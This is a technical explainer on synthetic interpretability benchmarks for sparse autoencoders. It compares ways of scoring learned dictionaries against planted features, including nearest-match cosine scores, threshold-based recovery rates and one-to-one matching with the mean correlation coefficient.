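# Comparing learned features with planted features in synthetic interpretability benchmarks

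## Planted features and what counts as recovering them

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals. Much of the work concerns activations, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network produces for each input. A single position in such a list (a neuron) often responds to several unrelated properties of the input. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations, hoping that each one represents a single property, such as "this text is in French". They call such a property, together with its direction, a feature.

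Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It produces a long list of candidate directions, but nobody has a list of the true ones to check them against. Synthetic benchmarks avoid this problem by using artificial activations. The experimenter chooses some directions, mixes them to make the activations, trains the SAE on the mixtures alone, and then compares the directions it learned with the chosen ones. The chosen directions, with their strengths, are the planted features. A dictionary is a set of directions whose sparse weighted sums reproduce the activations, so the benchmark compares a learned dictionary with a planted one.

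### Making one activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give a recipe that most of the field follows in some form. It starts with $N$ directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$, each a vector of length one in a space of $D$ dimensions. These stay fixed. For every new activation the program then decides which features fire: feature $i$ gets $z_i = 1$ with probability $p_i$ and $z_i = 0$ otherwise. Next it draws a strength for each feature that fires,

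$$c_i = z_i \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. Finally it adds everything up, with an optional constant offset $b$:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b.$$

The list of strengths $c$ is the planted code for that activation, and most of its entries are zero. In the simplest generator, each feature fires independently. More realistic generators make some features fire together, or let a feature fire only when its "parent" feature does.

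Our running example has three feature directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. If feature 1 fires with strength 2 and feature 2 with strength 1, with no offset, the activation is $2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5, 0.87)$. The SAE receives only these two coordinates as input.

Synthetic benchmarks vary widely in their dimensions, number of planted features, and how often and how strongly those features fire. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) plants 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly three active at a time, and draws their strengths from a normal distribution, so about half are negative. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) plants 256 features in 64 dimensions, each firing on at most one input in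 32, with strengths between 1 and 2. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) goes up to 768 dimensions, with 3,072 to 12,288 features and about 60 of them active on each input.

All of these set-ups have more features than dimensions, which is called superposition and is what makes the problem hard. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ perpendicular directions, so any more must overlap with others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), quotes a classical lower bound on the largest overlap between any two directions. For 256 directions in 64 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of at least about 0.11.

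Overlap between feature directions causes interference. In the example, projecting the activation onto $d_2$ to read off feature 2 gives zero, even though feature 2 is active with strength 1, because feature 1 points partly the other way and cancels it. If feature 1 were inactive, the projection would give the correct value. Sparsity matters because this interference is rare when few features are active at once.

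### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a list $f$ of $L$ numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation $\hat a$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically ReLU, and the $b$'s are constant offsets. Each entry of $f$ is a latent. Each latent has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which governs when it fires, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The row and column are separate weights, so training can get one right and the other wrong.

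The number of latents active on an average input is the L0 of the SAE. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the L0 low. In the older designs the penalty is the sum of the latents' absolute values (the L1 norm), multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

Another common design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input. Ideally, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ align with the planted directions $d_i$ and the latents reproduce the strengths $c_i$. This isn't guaranteed, because training rewards good sparse reconstruction and the loss doesn't include the planted directions.

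### Why good reconstruction does not settle it

The activation $(1.5, 0.87)$ was generated as $2d_1 + d_2$. A single direction 30 degrees above the horizontal, with a strength of 1.73, reconstructs it just as well. So does $3d_1 + 2d_2 + d_3$, since the three directions sum to zero. We can't tell from this activation alone which combination produced it.

More data does not help by itself. Write the planted dictionary as a matrix $D$ with the $d_i$ as its columns. For any invertible matrix $M$ of the right size,

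$$D c = (D M)(M^{-1} c),$$

so the dictionary $DM$ with the codes $M^{-1}c$ reproduces every activation in the data set exactly. What breaks the tie is sparsity, because for almost any choice of $M$ the new codes have many more nonzero entries than the old ones. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) draws the same line for networks trained with a cross-entropy loss: given enough capacity, the optimum fixes the underlying variables only up to an arbitrary linear transformation, and it takes sparsity, plus a condition on the directions, to recover them one by one.

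That condition, the spark condition, requires that no two different codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries produce the same activation. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that, under this condition, a suitable set of $k$-sparse codes determines the dictionary up to reordering and rescaling. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data, with an error proportional to the noise. For 256 features with eight active at a time, its formula gives roughly $7 \times 10^{17}$ activations as sufficient for the proof, while Plascencia's SAEs trained on 262,144. Far fewer than the formula gives may be enough in practice.

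Training may also fail to find features that the data determine. The theorems concern exact sparse codes, whereas an SAE computes its code in one pass through a nearly linear encoder. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such an encoder probably cannot express the usual solutions of the sparse coding problem, which are the only ones for which the practical guarantees exist.

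Plascencia's experiment shows that low reconstruction error can coincide with poor feature recovery. It used a plain ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty in 200 training runs over ten settings. The reconstruction error was well under one per cent of the signal in every setting. Plascencia then measured the cosine similarity between each planted direction and the closest learned direction, where 1 means that they coincide. The median ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings, below the 0.95 threshold for counting a feature as recovered. No run recovered all 256 features, and the runs together achieved 215 of 51,200 possible recoveries. Doubling the length of training or switching to the ordinary minibatch optimiser changed almost nothing.

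The codes help explain this result. The planted codes had between four and eight active features on an average input, while the learned codes had between 75 and 123, counting every latent above a tiny threshold, in a space of only 64 dimensions. With that many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct nearly any input, and the uniqueness theorems do not apply because the solution is not sparse. The experiment therefore does not contradict the theorems, nor does it show that SAEs always fail. Choi and colleagues used the same ratio of four features to each dimension, in a larger space and with proportionally fewer features active, and their ReLU SAE matched the planted directions with an average cosine of 0.983. With four times as many features in the same space, the average cosine fell to 0.367. Recovery depends heavily on the regime, and a low reconstruction error is not enough to identify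 the regime.

### Which differences to ignore

Whether a learned dictionary is "the same" as the planted one depends on which differences count. The candidates are differences in the order, length, or sign of the directions, and a rotation of the whole space.

The order of the learned latents doesn't matter, because the sum $\sum c_i d_i$ does not depend on the order of its terms. Planted feature 3 may be recovered as latent 1,207, for example. Every comparison therefore needs a way to decide which latent to compare with which planted feature, and much of the disagreement between scoring methods comes from that choice.

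Length is free too, so long as the code makes up for it. Twice the direction at half the strength gives the same activation. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) puts order and length into one definition: a factorisation of the data is "essentially unique" if every other one, with dictionary $D'$ and codes $B'$, satisfies

$$D = D' \Pi \Sigma, \qquad B = \Sigma^{-1} \Pi^{T} B',$$

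where $\Pi$ shuffles the columns and $\Sigma$ rescales them. Whatever the one does to the dictionary, the other undoes in the code.

If decoder directions can be any length, an SAE can reduce its L1 penalty without becoming sparser, by lengthening those directions and shrinking its latents. O'Neill and colleagues prevent this by fixing the decoder columns at length one, as most others do. Cosine similarity ignores length in any case.

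Sign is easy to get wrong because a reversed direction is equivalent to the original only if its strength can reverse too, since $(-c_i)(-d_i) = c_i d_i$. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) lists order and sign as the ambiguities that remain once all directions have unit length. This is correct for codes that may be negative, like those of O'Neill and colleagues, but not when the generator produces only positive strengths and the SAE's latents cannot go below zero. In that case $-d_i$ is a different feature, and a latent that points along it can only move the reconstruction in the direction opposite to $d_i$.

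If we replace each of the three directions $d_i$ in the plane with $-d_i$, an activation that consists of feature 1 alone at strength 2 needs two latents, $-d_2$ and $-d_3$, each at strength 2. Reconstruction is still perfect, but the code has twice as many active entries, and neither corresponds to feature 1. A score based on the absolute value of the cosine would still give this dictionary full marks. Plascencia's scoring keeps the sign, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the absolute value, so their rule accepts reversed latents even though their planted strengths are never negative.

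The last candidate is rotation, which includes reversing every direction in a plane (a 180-degree turn). A rotation preserves every angle between the directions, so a rotated dictionary is as good as the original for studying only internal geometry, such as which features lie close together or opposite each other. But a learned dictionary must also reconstruct $a$, and the rotated directions $Rd_i$ with the original strengths give $Ra$, a different activation. Different strengths might reconstruct $a$, but they would require more active latents, as in the example. Rotation is therefore an error when both dictionaries are in the same activation space. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare the decoder columns with the planted directions without rotating either set first.

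The situation is different when a later part of the model can compensate for the change. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying an invertible matrix to a word embedding, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives exactly the same model in different coordinates. Two separately trained networks may differ in just this way, and the paper's small trained model also has a rotation symmetry.

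### Inputs that never became features

That small trained model is the other common source of synthetic activations, and it works differently from the recipe above. The experimenter makes a sparse list of inputs $x$ and trains a network to squeeze it through a narrow layer and get it back out:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T} h + b).$$

The activations to study are the hidden vectors $h$. Input $x_i$ lies along column $W_i$ of the weight matrix, so here too one can look up the true directions. But training chose them, and training may also have chosen to leave some inputs out. With five inputs of varying importance and two hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the network kept only the two most important when the inputs were dense. When each input was zero 80% of the time it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.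 (In the opposite pairs the sign is the only thing that tells one input from the other, which is another reason to be careful with absolute values.)

An input the model drops has a column of nearly zero length, so it barely affects $h$, and no method that works from $h$ could find it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, fed 32 inputs to a model with 8 hidden dimensions, and the trained network represented 22 and dropped 10. An SAE that recovered all 22 would have found everything it could, but would score only 69% against the full list of inputs.

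So before scoring anything, one has to count the inputs the network represents, using the length of each input's column. Elhage and colleagues sum the squared lengths, which are about one for a represented input and zero for a dropped one. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses a related count, also based on the lengths, to distinguish networks that represent all their inputs from those that sacrifice some. Another popular statistic estimates how much of a dimension an input has to itself, but Bal shows that it can mislead in both directions. It gives a perfect 1.0 to an input whose column is a millionth of normal size. In a model with 160 inputs and 20 dimensions, it gave about 0.08 to every input, low enough to suggest that the network had dropped them all, even though the squared lengths averaged 1.40.

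### Directions, codes and effects

So far, "recovering a feature" has mostly meant finding its direction. One can also compare codes, by checking whether the latent fires on the right inputs and with the right strength, or compare the effects of interventions, by changing a latent and checking whether the network's output changes as it should. Shi and colleagues require separate evidence for the claim that a direction has been recovered and the claim that it has a causal role.

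An SAE can recover the planted directions more accurately than the planted codes. In the run by Choi and colleagues where the directions matched at 0.983, the correlation between planted and learned codes was only 0.833. When they froze the decoder, discarded the encoder, and searched again for the best sparse code for each activation, the correlation rose to 0.975, so the encoder had caused most of the shortfall. O'Neill and colleagues prove that some shortfall is unavoidable for a one-step encoder when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. A better search for codes cannot make up for bad directions. In the hardest setting, where a TopK SAE matched the planted directions at only 0.181, the code correlation was 0.023 both before and after the new search.

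Comparing effects requires more setup than comparing directions or codes. To test an effect, Bal switches a latent off, or pushes the activation along the latent's decoder direction, then passes the result through the toy model's output stage to see which outputs change. Activations made by the direct recipe don't come from a network, so they have no outputs to change, and only directions and codes can be compared.

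## Nearest-match scoring in the first sparse autoencoder experiments

The first sparse autoencoder (SAE) experiments compared only the directions of learned and planted features. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, wanted to know whether an SAE would find the planted directions. It seemed quite possible that it would learn other directions that reconstructed the data just as well. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* reports that they were slightly surprised when the simplest design worked.

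### The 2022 experiment

The researchers drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and built each activation from about five of them, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To choose which features fired, the program sampled from a normal distribution with a random covariance matrix and turned each coordinate into a probability. It then shrank the probabilities exponentially along the list, so that later features fired less often, and rescaled them to keep an average of five active features. Each feature was then switched on or off independently according to its probability, so any correlation between features came from their probabilities rising and falling together. The researchers tried only one level of correlation.

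The SAE had a ReLU encoder, decoder columns of length one, and the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{D}\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha}{L}\lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

The researchers varied the penalty $\alpha$ and the number of latents $L$. They scored each run by taking every planted direction $d_i$, finding the decoder column $w_j$ with the highest cosine similarity to it, and averaging those best similarities:

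$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\, \cos(d_i, w_j).$$

The mean max cosine similarity doesn't depend on the order of the latents, and it works for dictionaries of different sizes. It uses the signed cosine, so a latent that points in the opposite direction from a planted feature doesn't count as a match.

With 512 latents, the SAE recovered the planted features when the penalty $\alpha$ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. A lower penalty could give good reconstruction but poor recovery, and a higher one left too few latents firing. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as planted features recovered the features almost completely, though the MMCS fell slowly as the dictionaries grew.

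Larger dictionaries also needed a larger $\alpha$, at least partly because the loss divides $\alpha$ by $L$. An SAE with eight times as many latents therefore receives an eighth of the penalty for the same total activity. Sharkey later called this division "pretty silly", since adding latents should not weaken the penalty when the number of planted features stays the same.

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* (Peigné, 2023) reports MMCS for similar data, with 256, 512 or 1,024 features in 128 dimensions. An SAE with the usual orthogonal starting weights began below 0.30 and could reach 0.99 with training. Using randomly chosen activations as the starting directions instead gave an MMCS of about 0.65 before any training. Each activation is a sum of a few planted directions and points roughly towards the strongest of them, so a dictionary of activations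 gets a middling score without learning to separate the features.

Starting from raw activations brought the MMCS to 0.95 sooner in two of the three set-ups, but beyond that point the orthogonal start was always faster. Peigné guessed that the last few hundredths depend on rare features. Rare features could still be missing at an MMCS of 0.95, since the average would be the same if nine features in ten matched perfectly and the tenth had a similarity of only 0.5.

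### Two scores under one name

The formula above averages over planted features. Averaging over latents instead gives a different score,

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \max_{i}\, \cos(w_j, d_i),$$

which also goes by the name MMCS. The first version, from planted to learned, measures how well the dictionary covers the planted features. The second, from learned to planted, measures how close the average latent is to some planted feature. The table gives both for ten orthogonal planted features and several imaginary dictionaries.

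| Learned dictionary | Planted to learned | Learned to planted |
|---|---|---|
| Ten latents, all copies of feature 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Seven latents, each a different feature | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Twenty latents, two copies of each feature | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten exact latents, plus 90 halfway between two features | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Five latents, each halfway between a different pair | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If ten latents all copy the same one of ten planted features, the learned-to-planted score is perfect because each latent has an exact match. In the planted-to-learned score, the copied feature contributes 1 and the other nine contribute 0. Reporting only the learned-to-planted score could therefore make a dictionary look perfect when it has missed nine of the ten features.

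Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used the planted-to-learned score, which detects missing features but ignores surplus latents. Of their dictionaries that recovered nearly all the planted features, the largest had 4,096 latents, and at most 512 of those could affect the score. The other 3,584 could have been dead, redundant or meaningless. Neither this score nor the learned-to-planted score detects exact duplicates, and Conjecture's post lists this failure among the reasons to look for a better metric.

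The most worrying result is in the last row of the table, where each latent blends two features and gets credit for both. This dictionary isolates no feature, yet its planted-to-learned score is slightly higher than that of the dictionary with seven features exactly right. The problem is worse when planted features overlap. If two planted features have a cosine of 0.9, a latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.97 with both. One-to-one matching prevents this double credit by letting each latent count for only one feature.

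The direction of comparison matters in real models too. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents trained on the language model GPT-2. Finding the closest match for each latent in the smaller SAE gives 768 similarities, while doing so for the larger SAE gives 1,536. One latent in the larger SAE has a counterpart in the smaller one with a similarity of 0.99, but for another, which fires on "make sure", the closest match has a similarity of only 0.35. That second latent lowers the average over the larger SAE, but it may not count towards the average over the smaller one, because it may not be the closest match for any latent there.

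### From planted features to a real network

The best settings on the synthetic data, judged by MMCS, were as many latents as planted features and $\alpha$ between 0.03 and 0.3. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then looked for signs that could identify the same settings without access to the planted features, since the features of a real network aren't known in advance.

The researchers proposed three signs of a good dictionary size and penalty. The first was the absence of latents that never fire, which start to appear when the dictionary or the penalty is too large. The largest dictionary and penalty without any such latents (512 latents, $\alpha = 0.177$) fell within the good range. The second was a stretch over which the losses barely changed as $\alpha$ rose. The third was the MMCS between two learned dictionaries, averaged over the directions of the smaller one. Two dictionaries that have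 both found the planted features should agree, while dictionaries that have missed them can differ in many ways. The researchers expected this score to peak when the smaller dictionary was the right size, and reported that it did.

The third sign has a weakness because the score is averaged over the smaller dictionary's directions. Suppose a dictionary with only 256 latents learns the 256 most common features exactly. Each of its directions then has a perfect match in a larger dictionary that has learned all 512 features, so the score is 1.0 even though the smaller dictionary is missing half of them. Conjecture mentions in its post that a small dictionary might learn only the most common features, but still predicts a lower score for it. That prediction is more likely to hold if a small dictionary learns mixtures of features.

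The results looked quite different on a small language model with 31 million parameters, where the MMCS between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. Sharkey later suspected that the SAEs had not been trained for long enough. The synthetic data were also rather easy, with only two features per dimension. In *Minor sparse coding update* (2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge raised this to eight, made the firing frequencies follow a power law, and stopped using flat losses as a sign.

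### Counting features above a bar

An average can't tell us how many features an SAE has recovered. The alternative is to set a bar and count the planted features that have at least one latent above it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, call the resulting share the Feature Recovery Rate:

$$\mathrm{FRR} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\Big\{\, i : \max_j |\cos(d_i, w_j)| \ge \tau \Big\}.$$

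Rather than pick a round number for $\tau$, they derive it from the planted features. Let $\theta$ be the smallest angle between any two of them. A latent recovers a feature if it lies within $\theta/3$ of it:

$$\tau = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\arccos \max_{i \ne k} \cos(d_i, d_k)\right).$$

If $\theta$ is the smallest angle between any two planted directions, cones with a half-angle of $\theta/3$ around those directions can't overlap, so no latent should count for two features. Any half-angle under $\theta/2$ would prevent overlap, but $\theta/3$ leaves some space between the cones. For orthogonal features, the cosine threshold is 0.87. Some of the simulations use 384 random directions in 100 dimensions, where the closest pair should have a cosine of about 0.4, giving a threshold of about 0.93. A single pair with a cosine of 0.9 would raise the threshold to 0.99 for every feature, which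 is strict but excludes the latent halfway between the two.

The guarantee has a small flaw because the FRR takes the absolute value of the cosine, while the rule for the bar uses signed cosines. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, the rule gives a bar of 0.77. A latent 30 degrees from $d_1$ toward $d_2$ has a cosine of 0.87 with $d_1$ and $-0.87$ with $d_3$, so it counts as recovering both. This matters less with many random directions in a high-dimensional space, because the closest pair and the most nearly opposite pair are about equally far from perpendicular.

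In the basic simulation, Chen and colleagues mix a fixed number of randomly chosen features, all at the same strength. Their training method, bias adaptation, adjusts each latent's bias until the latent fires on a chosen fraction $p$ of the inputs. They prove that it recovers every feature under certain conditions, including a suitable $p$. With 128 features, three of them active at a time, the suitable range for $p$ in theory is roughly 0.8% to 3.9%. The simulation, with 512 latents, had high recovery rates in this range and at some values outside it. With 65,536 features in relatively few dimensions, the highest workable $p$ grew in proportion to the number of dimensions, as the theory predicts.

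For 384 features, with three active and $p$ at 1%, the proof's formula requires about 384 million latents, whereas the experiments used at most three times as many latents as features. The authors attribute the gap to duplicates. The proof treats each latent as if it learned alone, so many latents may learn the same feature. In ordinary training, once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction error no longer contains it, so learning it again in another latent would do little to reduce the error. An FRR alone wouldn't reveal duplicates, because it counts a feature once however many latents match it.

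Another experiment split the features into a common half and a rare half. Recovery fell sharply when the rare features appeared less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. A sparse autoencoder variant that gives different groups of latents different firing rates still learned a good part of the rare features when this ratio was below 0.1. When the halves differed in strength instead of frequency, the stronger features were easier to recover, and grouping the latents made no clear difference.

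All such rates depend on the threshold for counting a feature as recovered. The five halfway latents in the table recover all ten features at a threshold of 0.70 and none at 0.75, while the seven exact latents recover seven at either threshold. In Plascencia's runs, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.47 would have raised the recovered share from 0.4% to half or more with the same dictionaries.

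The choice of threshold matters less when the similarities form two separate groups. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* reports this pattern among six SAEs, with between 256 and 8,192 latents, trained on a small language model. Many latents had a close match in the other SAEs, many had a poor one, and few fell in between. Any threshold between the two groups gives nearly the same count, but few latents may have a similarity near the mean. Plotting the recovery rate against the threshold would show whether the similarities are split this way. Chen and colleagues make this kind of plot when comparing training runs on a real language model, but they count latents that recur in every run because the model has no planted features.

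### Lengths that the cosine ignores

Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length. This is not a problem when decoder columns have a fixed length, but some methods must recover the length as well as the direction.

Stochastic parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple pieces that should add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested it in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) on small networks, including the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The natural pieces in that model are the columns of the weight matrix, one for each input feature. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) had already used these columns as the true answer for an earlier method.

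Bushnaq and colleagues report the MMCS together with the mean ratio of learned length to true length. If every piece had the right direction but only 80% of the right length, the MMCS would be 1.0 and the ratio would be 0.8. Both scores were close to 1 on two toy models, closer than with the earlier method. Because the ratio is an average, a piece that is 20% too short and another that is 20% too long would cancel out.

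In an SAE with decoder columns of length one, the same error can go unnoticed in the latent activations. Suppose a planted feature is active with strength 2, its latent has exactly the right direction, and the penalty $\lambda$ is 1. Training then minimises $(2 - f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1.5$. The direction scores 1.0, but the strength is 25% too low. In a later comment on Conjecture's post, Sharkey expected the L1 penalty to cause this kind of undershooting systematically. The ratio of learned to planted strengths reveals the error, which the decoder columns can't because their lengths are fixed.

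## One-to-one matching and the mean correlation coefficient

Nearest-match scores such as MMCS let one latent count as the match for several planted features. To prevent this, researchers pair latents with features so that each belongs to at most one pair, then average the similarities of the pairs. Interpretability papers call this average the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), though they don't all apply it to the same thing.

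### Choosing the pairs

The table gives the similarities between three planted features, which this example calls $f_1$ to $f_3$, and three learned directions, $d_1$ to $d_3$.

| | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $d_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| $f_2$ | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| $f_3$ | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

If we match each planted feature to its nearest latent, $f_1$ and $f_2$ both match $d_1$, $f_3$ matches $d_2$, and $d_3$ is left unmatched. The average is 0.85.

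Greedy pairing is the simplest way to make the pairs one-to-one. It takes the highest number in the table, crosses out that row and column, and repeats. Here it pairs $f_1$ with $d_1$ (0.95), then $f_3$ with $d_2$ (0.70), which leaves $f_2$ with $d_3$ (0.15), for an average of 0.60. Pairing $f_1$ with $d_2$ (0.75), $f_2$ with $d_1$ (0.90) and $f_3$ with $d_3$ (0.20) gives a slightly higher average of 0.617.

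Finding the pairs with the highest total is called the assignment problem. Three features allow only six complete matchings, so we can try them all, but 16 features allow about 21 trillion. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the dictionary size. (Some papers call it the Munkres algorithm, after James Munkres, who analysed it in 1957.)

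The algorithm relies on a simple fact. Every complete matching uses exactly one entry from each row and one from each column, so adding a constant to a whole row or column changes all the totals equally and leaves the best matching the same. The first step replaces each similarity with its shortfall from the highest similarity in its row. The second step subtracts the smallest shortfall in each column from that column. In the example this changes only the third column, by 0.50:

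| | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $d_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| $f_3$ | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

No entry is negative, so any complete matching that uses only zeros must be the best. There isn't one yet, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ each have a single zero and both are at $d_1$. The cheapest alternative for either of them is $d_2$ for $f_1$, at 0.20. The algorithm therefore subtracts 0.20 from the rows of $f_1$ and $f_2$ and adds 0.20 to the column of $d_1$, so that nothing becomes negative:

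| | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $d_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| $f_3$ | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Now $f_2$ can have $d_1$, $f_1$ can have $d_2$, and $f_3$ can have $d_3$, all at zero. Larger tables need many such adjustments.

The best matching pairs $f_1$ with $d_2$, at a similarity of 0.75, even though $f_1$ has a similarity of 0.95 with $d_1$. Matching $d_1$ to $f_1$ instead would raise $f_1$'s similarity by less than it would lower $f_2$'s. We therefore can't read the pair $f_1$–$d_2$ as "$d_2$ is the latent for $f_1$". Using the pairs as labels would label $d_1$ as $f_2$, although $d_1$ is closer to $f_1$. The matching method also affects which features count as recovered. With a threshold of 0.9, greedy pairing recovers only $f_1$, the best matching recovers only $f_2$, and nearest match recovers both with the same latent.

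The distinction matters when a benchmark uses both kinds of pairs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the MCC from the best one-to-one matching, but when they check whether a latent fires on the right inputs, they compare it with its nearest planted feature. In the example, $d_1$ would be matched with $f_2$ for the MCC but compared with $f_1$ in the firing test.

### From source signals to decoder directions

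The MCC comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. Researchers test ICA methods by mixing artificial signals and comparing the recovered signals with the originals. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) mixed 20 artificial signals with a neural network and reported the mean correlation coefficients between the true values and their estimates. Their method could recover each signal only up to a function such as its absolute value, so they applied that function to the true signals before comparing. For a fair comparison, they also took absolute values of the other methods' outputs.

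*ICE-BeeM* (2020) computes the Pearson correlation between every true signal and every recovered one, solves the assignment problem to pair them, and averages the correlations over the pairs. Applied to an SAE, this procedure compares codes, correlating a planted feature's strengths over many inputs with a latent's values on the same inputs. For its image data, *ICE-BeeM* finds the pairs on one half of the test set and scores them on the other half, so that chance correlations picked up in the matching don't inflate the score.

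Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average and then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It ignores constant factors, so a latent that is always 25% too weak gets the same score as one with the right strength. A curved relationship lowers the score, sometimes too much. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) gives the example of a signal and its square, whose correlation can be zero even though one determines the other. It pairs the signals first, trains a small network on half the data to make the relationship within each pair linear, and measures the correlation on the other half. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) instead uses rank correlation, which curvature doesn't affect as long as the relationship always rises or always falls.

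ICA also has scores for directions. *Robustifying Independent Component Analysis by Adjusting for Group-Wise Stationary Noise* (2018) mentions two, the Amari measure and the minimum distance index. The minimum distance index multiplies the learned unmixing matrix by the true mixing matrix and measures how far the product is from a reordered and rescaled identity matrix. Computing it also reduces to an assignment problem.

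In interpretability, the name MCC moved from signals to directions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the metric from the ICA literature but define it on the columns of two dictionaries. For $N$ planted directions $p_i$ and $L$ decoder columns $w_j$, all of length one, their score is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(N, L)} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |p_i \cdot w_j|,$$

where $M$ ranges over the one-to-one matchings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the same formula. It contains no inputs and no latent values, so replacing the encoder with random numbers would leave the score unchanged. An ICA researcher who read "MCC = 0.98" would reasonably assume that the codes were nearly right, but in the experiment by Choi and colleagues they were clearly worse than the directions.

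O'Neill and colleagues report both kinds of score and define them with one formula, the mean absolute Pearson correlation over matched pairs. For codes, this is the ICA version. For directions, it correlates the coordinates of two vectors. This is not quite the cosine, because Pearson correlation first subtracts each vector's average coordinate. Two directions along different axes of an eight-dimensional space have a cosine of 0 but a Pearson correlation of −0.14. In a plane, almost any two directions have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, even if they are 120 degrees apart. The difference is negligible for typical directions in hundreds of dimensions, but O'Neill and colleagues' main experiments use only eight.

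### Sixteen features and four ways to compute a code

O'Neill and colleagues wanted to know how much an SAE loses by computing its code in a single step. On their data, with 16 planted features in eight dimensions and three active at a time, they compared four methods:

- an ordinary SAE
- the same decoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) as the encoder, which has at least one extra layer
- sparse coding, which has no encoder and searches for a good code for each activation by gradient descent
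- a trained SAE whose encoder they replaced with such a search at test time

The SAE and the MLP were first trained with the planted codes as targets, so only the encoders needed training. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, reached a code MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE's. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 of them active at a time.

Next they fixed the decoder to the planted directions and trained only the encoder. The MLPs' codes scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's. Using search to improve the SAE's codes raised their score above the MLPs'.

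In the third set-up, the methods had to learn both the directions and the codes, as they would on a real network. O'Neill and colleagues used 2,048 activations, half of them for testing, and ran each method five times. The two kinds of MCC now ranked the methods differently. On codes, the SAE, the MLP and the SAE with search scored similarly, with the MLP slightly ahead, and sparse coding scored more than 10% higher. On directions, the MLP and sparse coding beat the SAE by about 10%. The MLP's better encoder therefore helped it learn better directions during training but improved the codes only a little.

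The search at test time helped most with the planted directions and hardly at all with the directions the SAE had learned. This suggests that errors in the learned directions limited the quality of the codes. Sparse coding still produced the best codes in nearly all the combinations of size and sparsity that the researchers tried.

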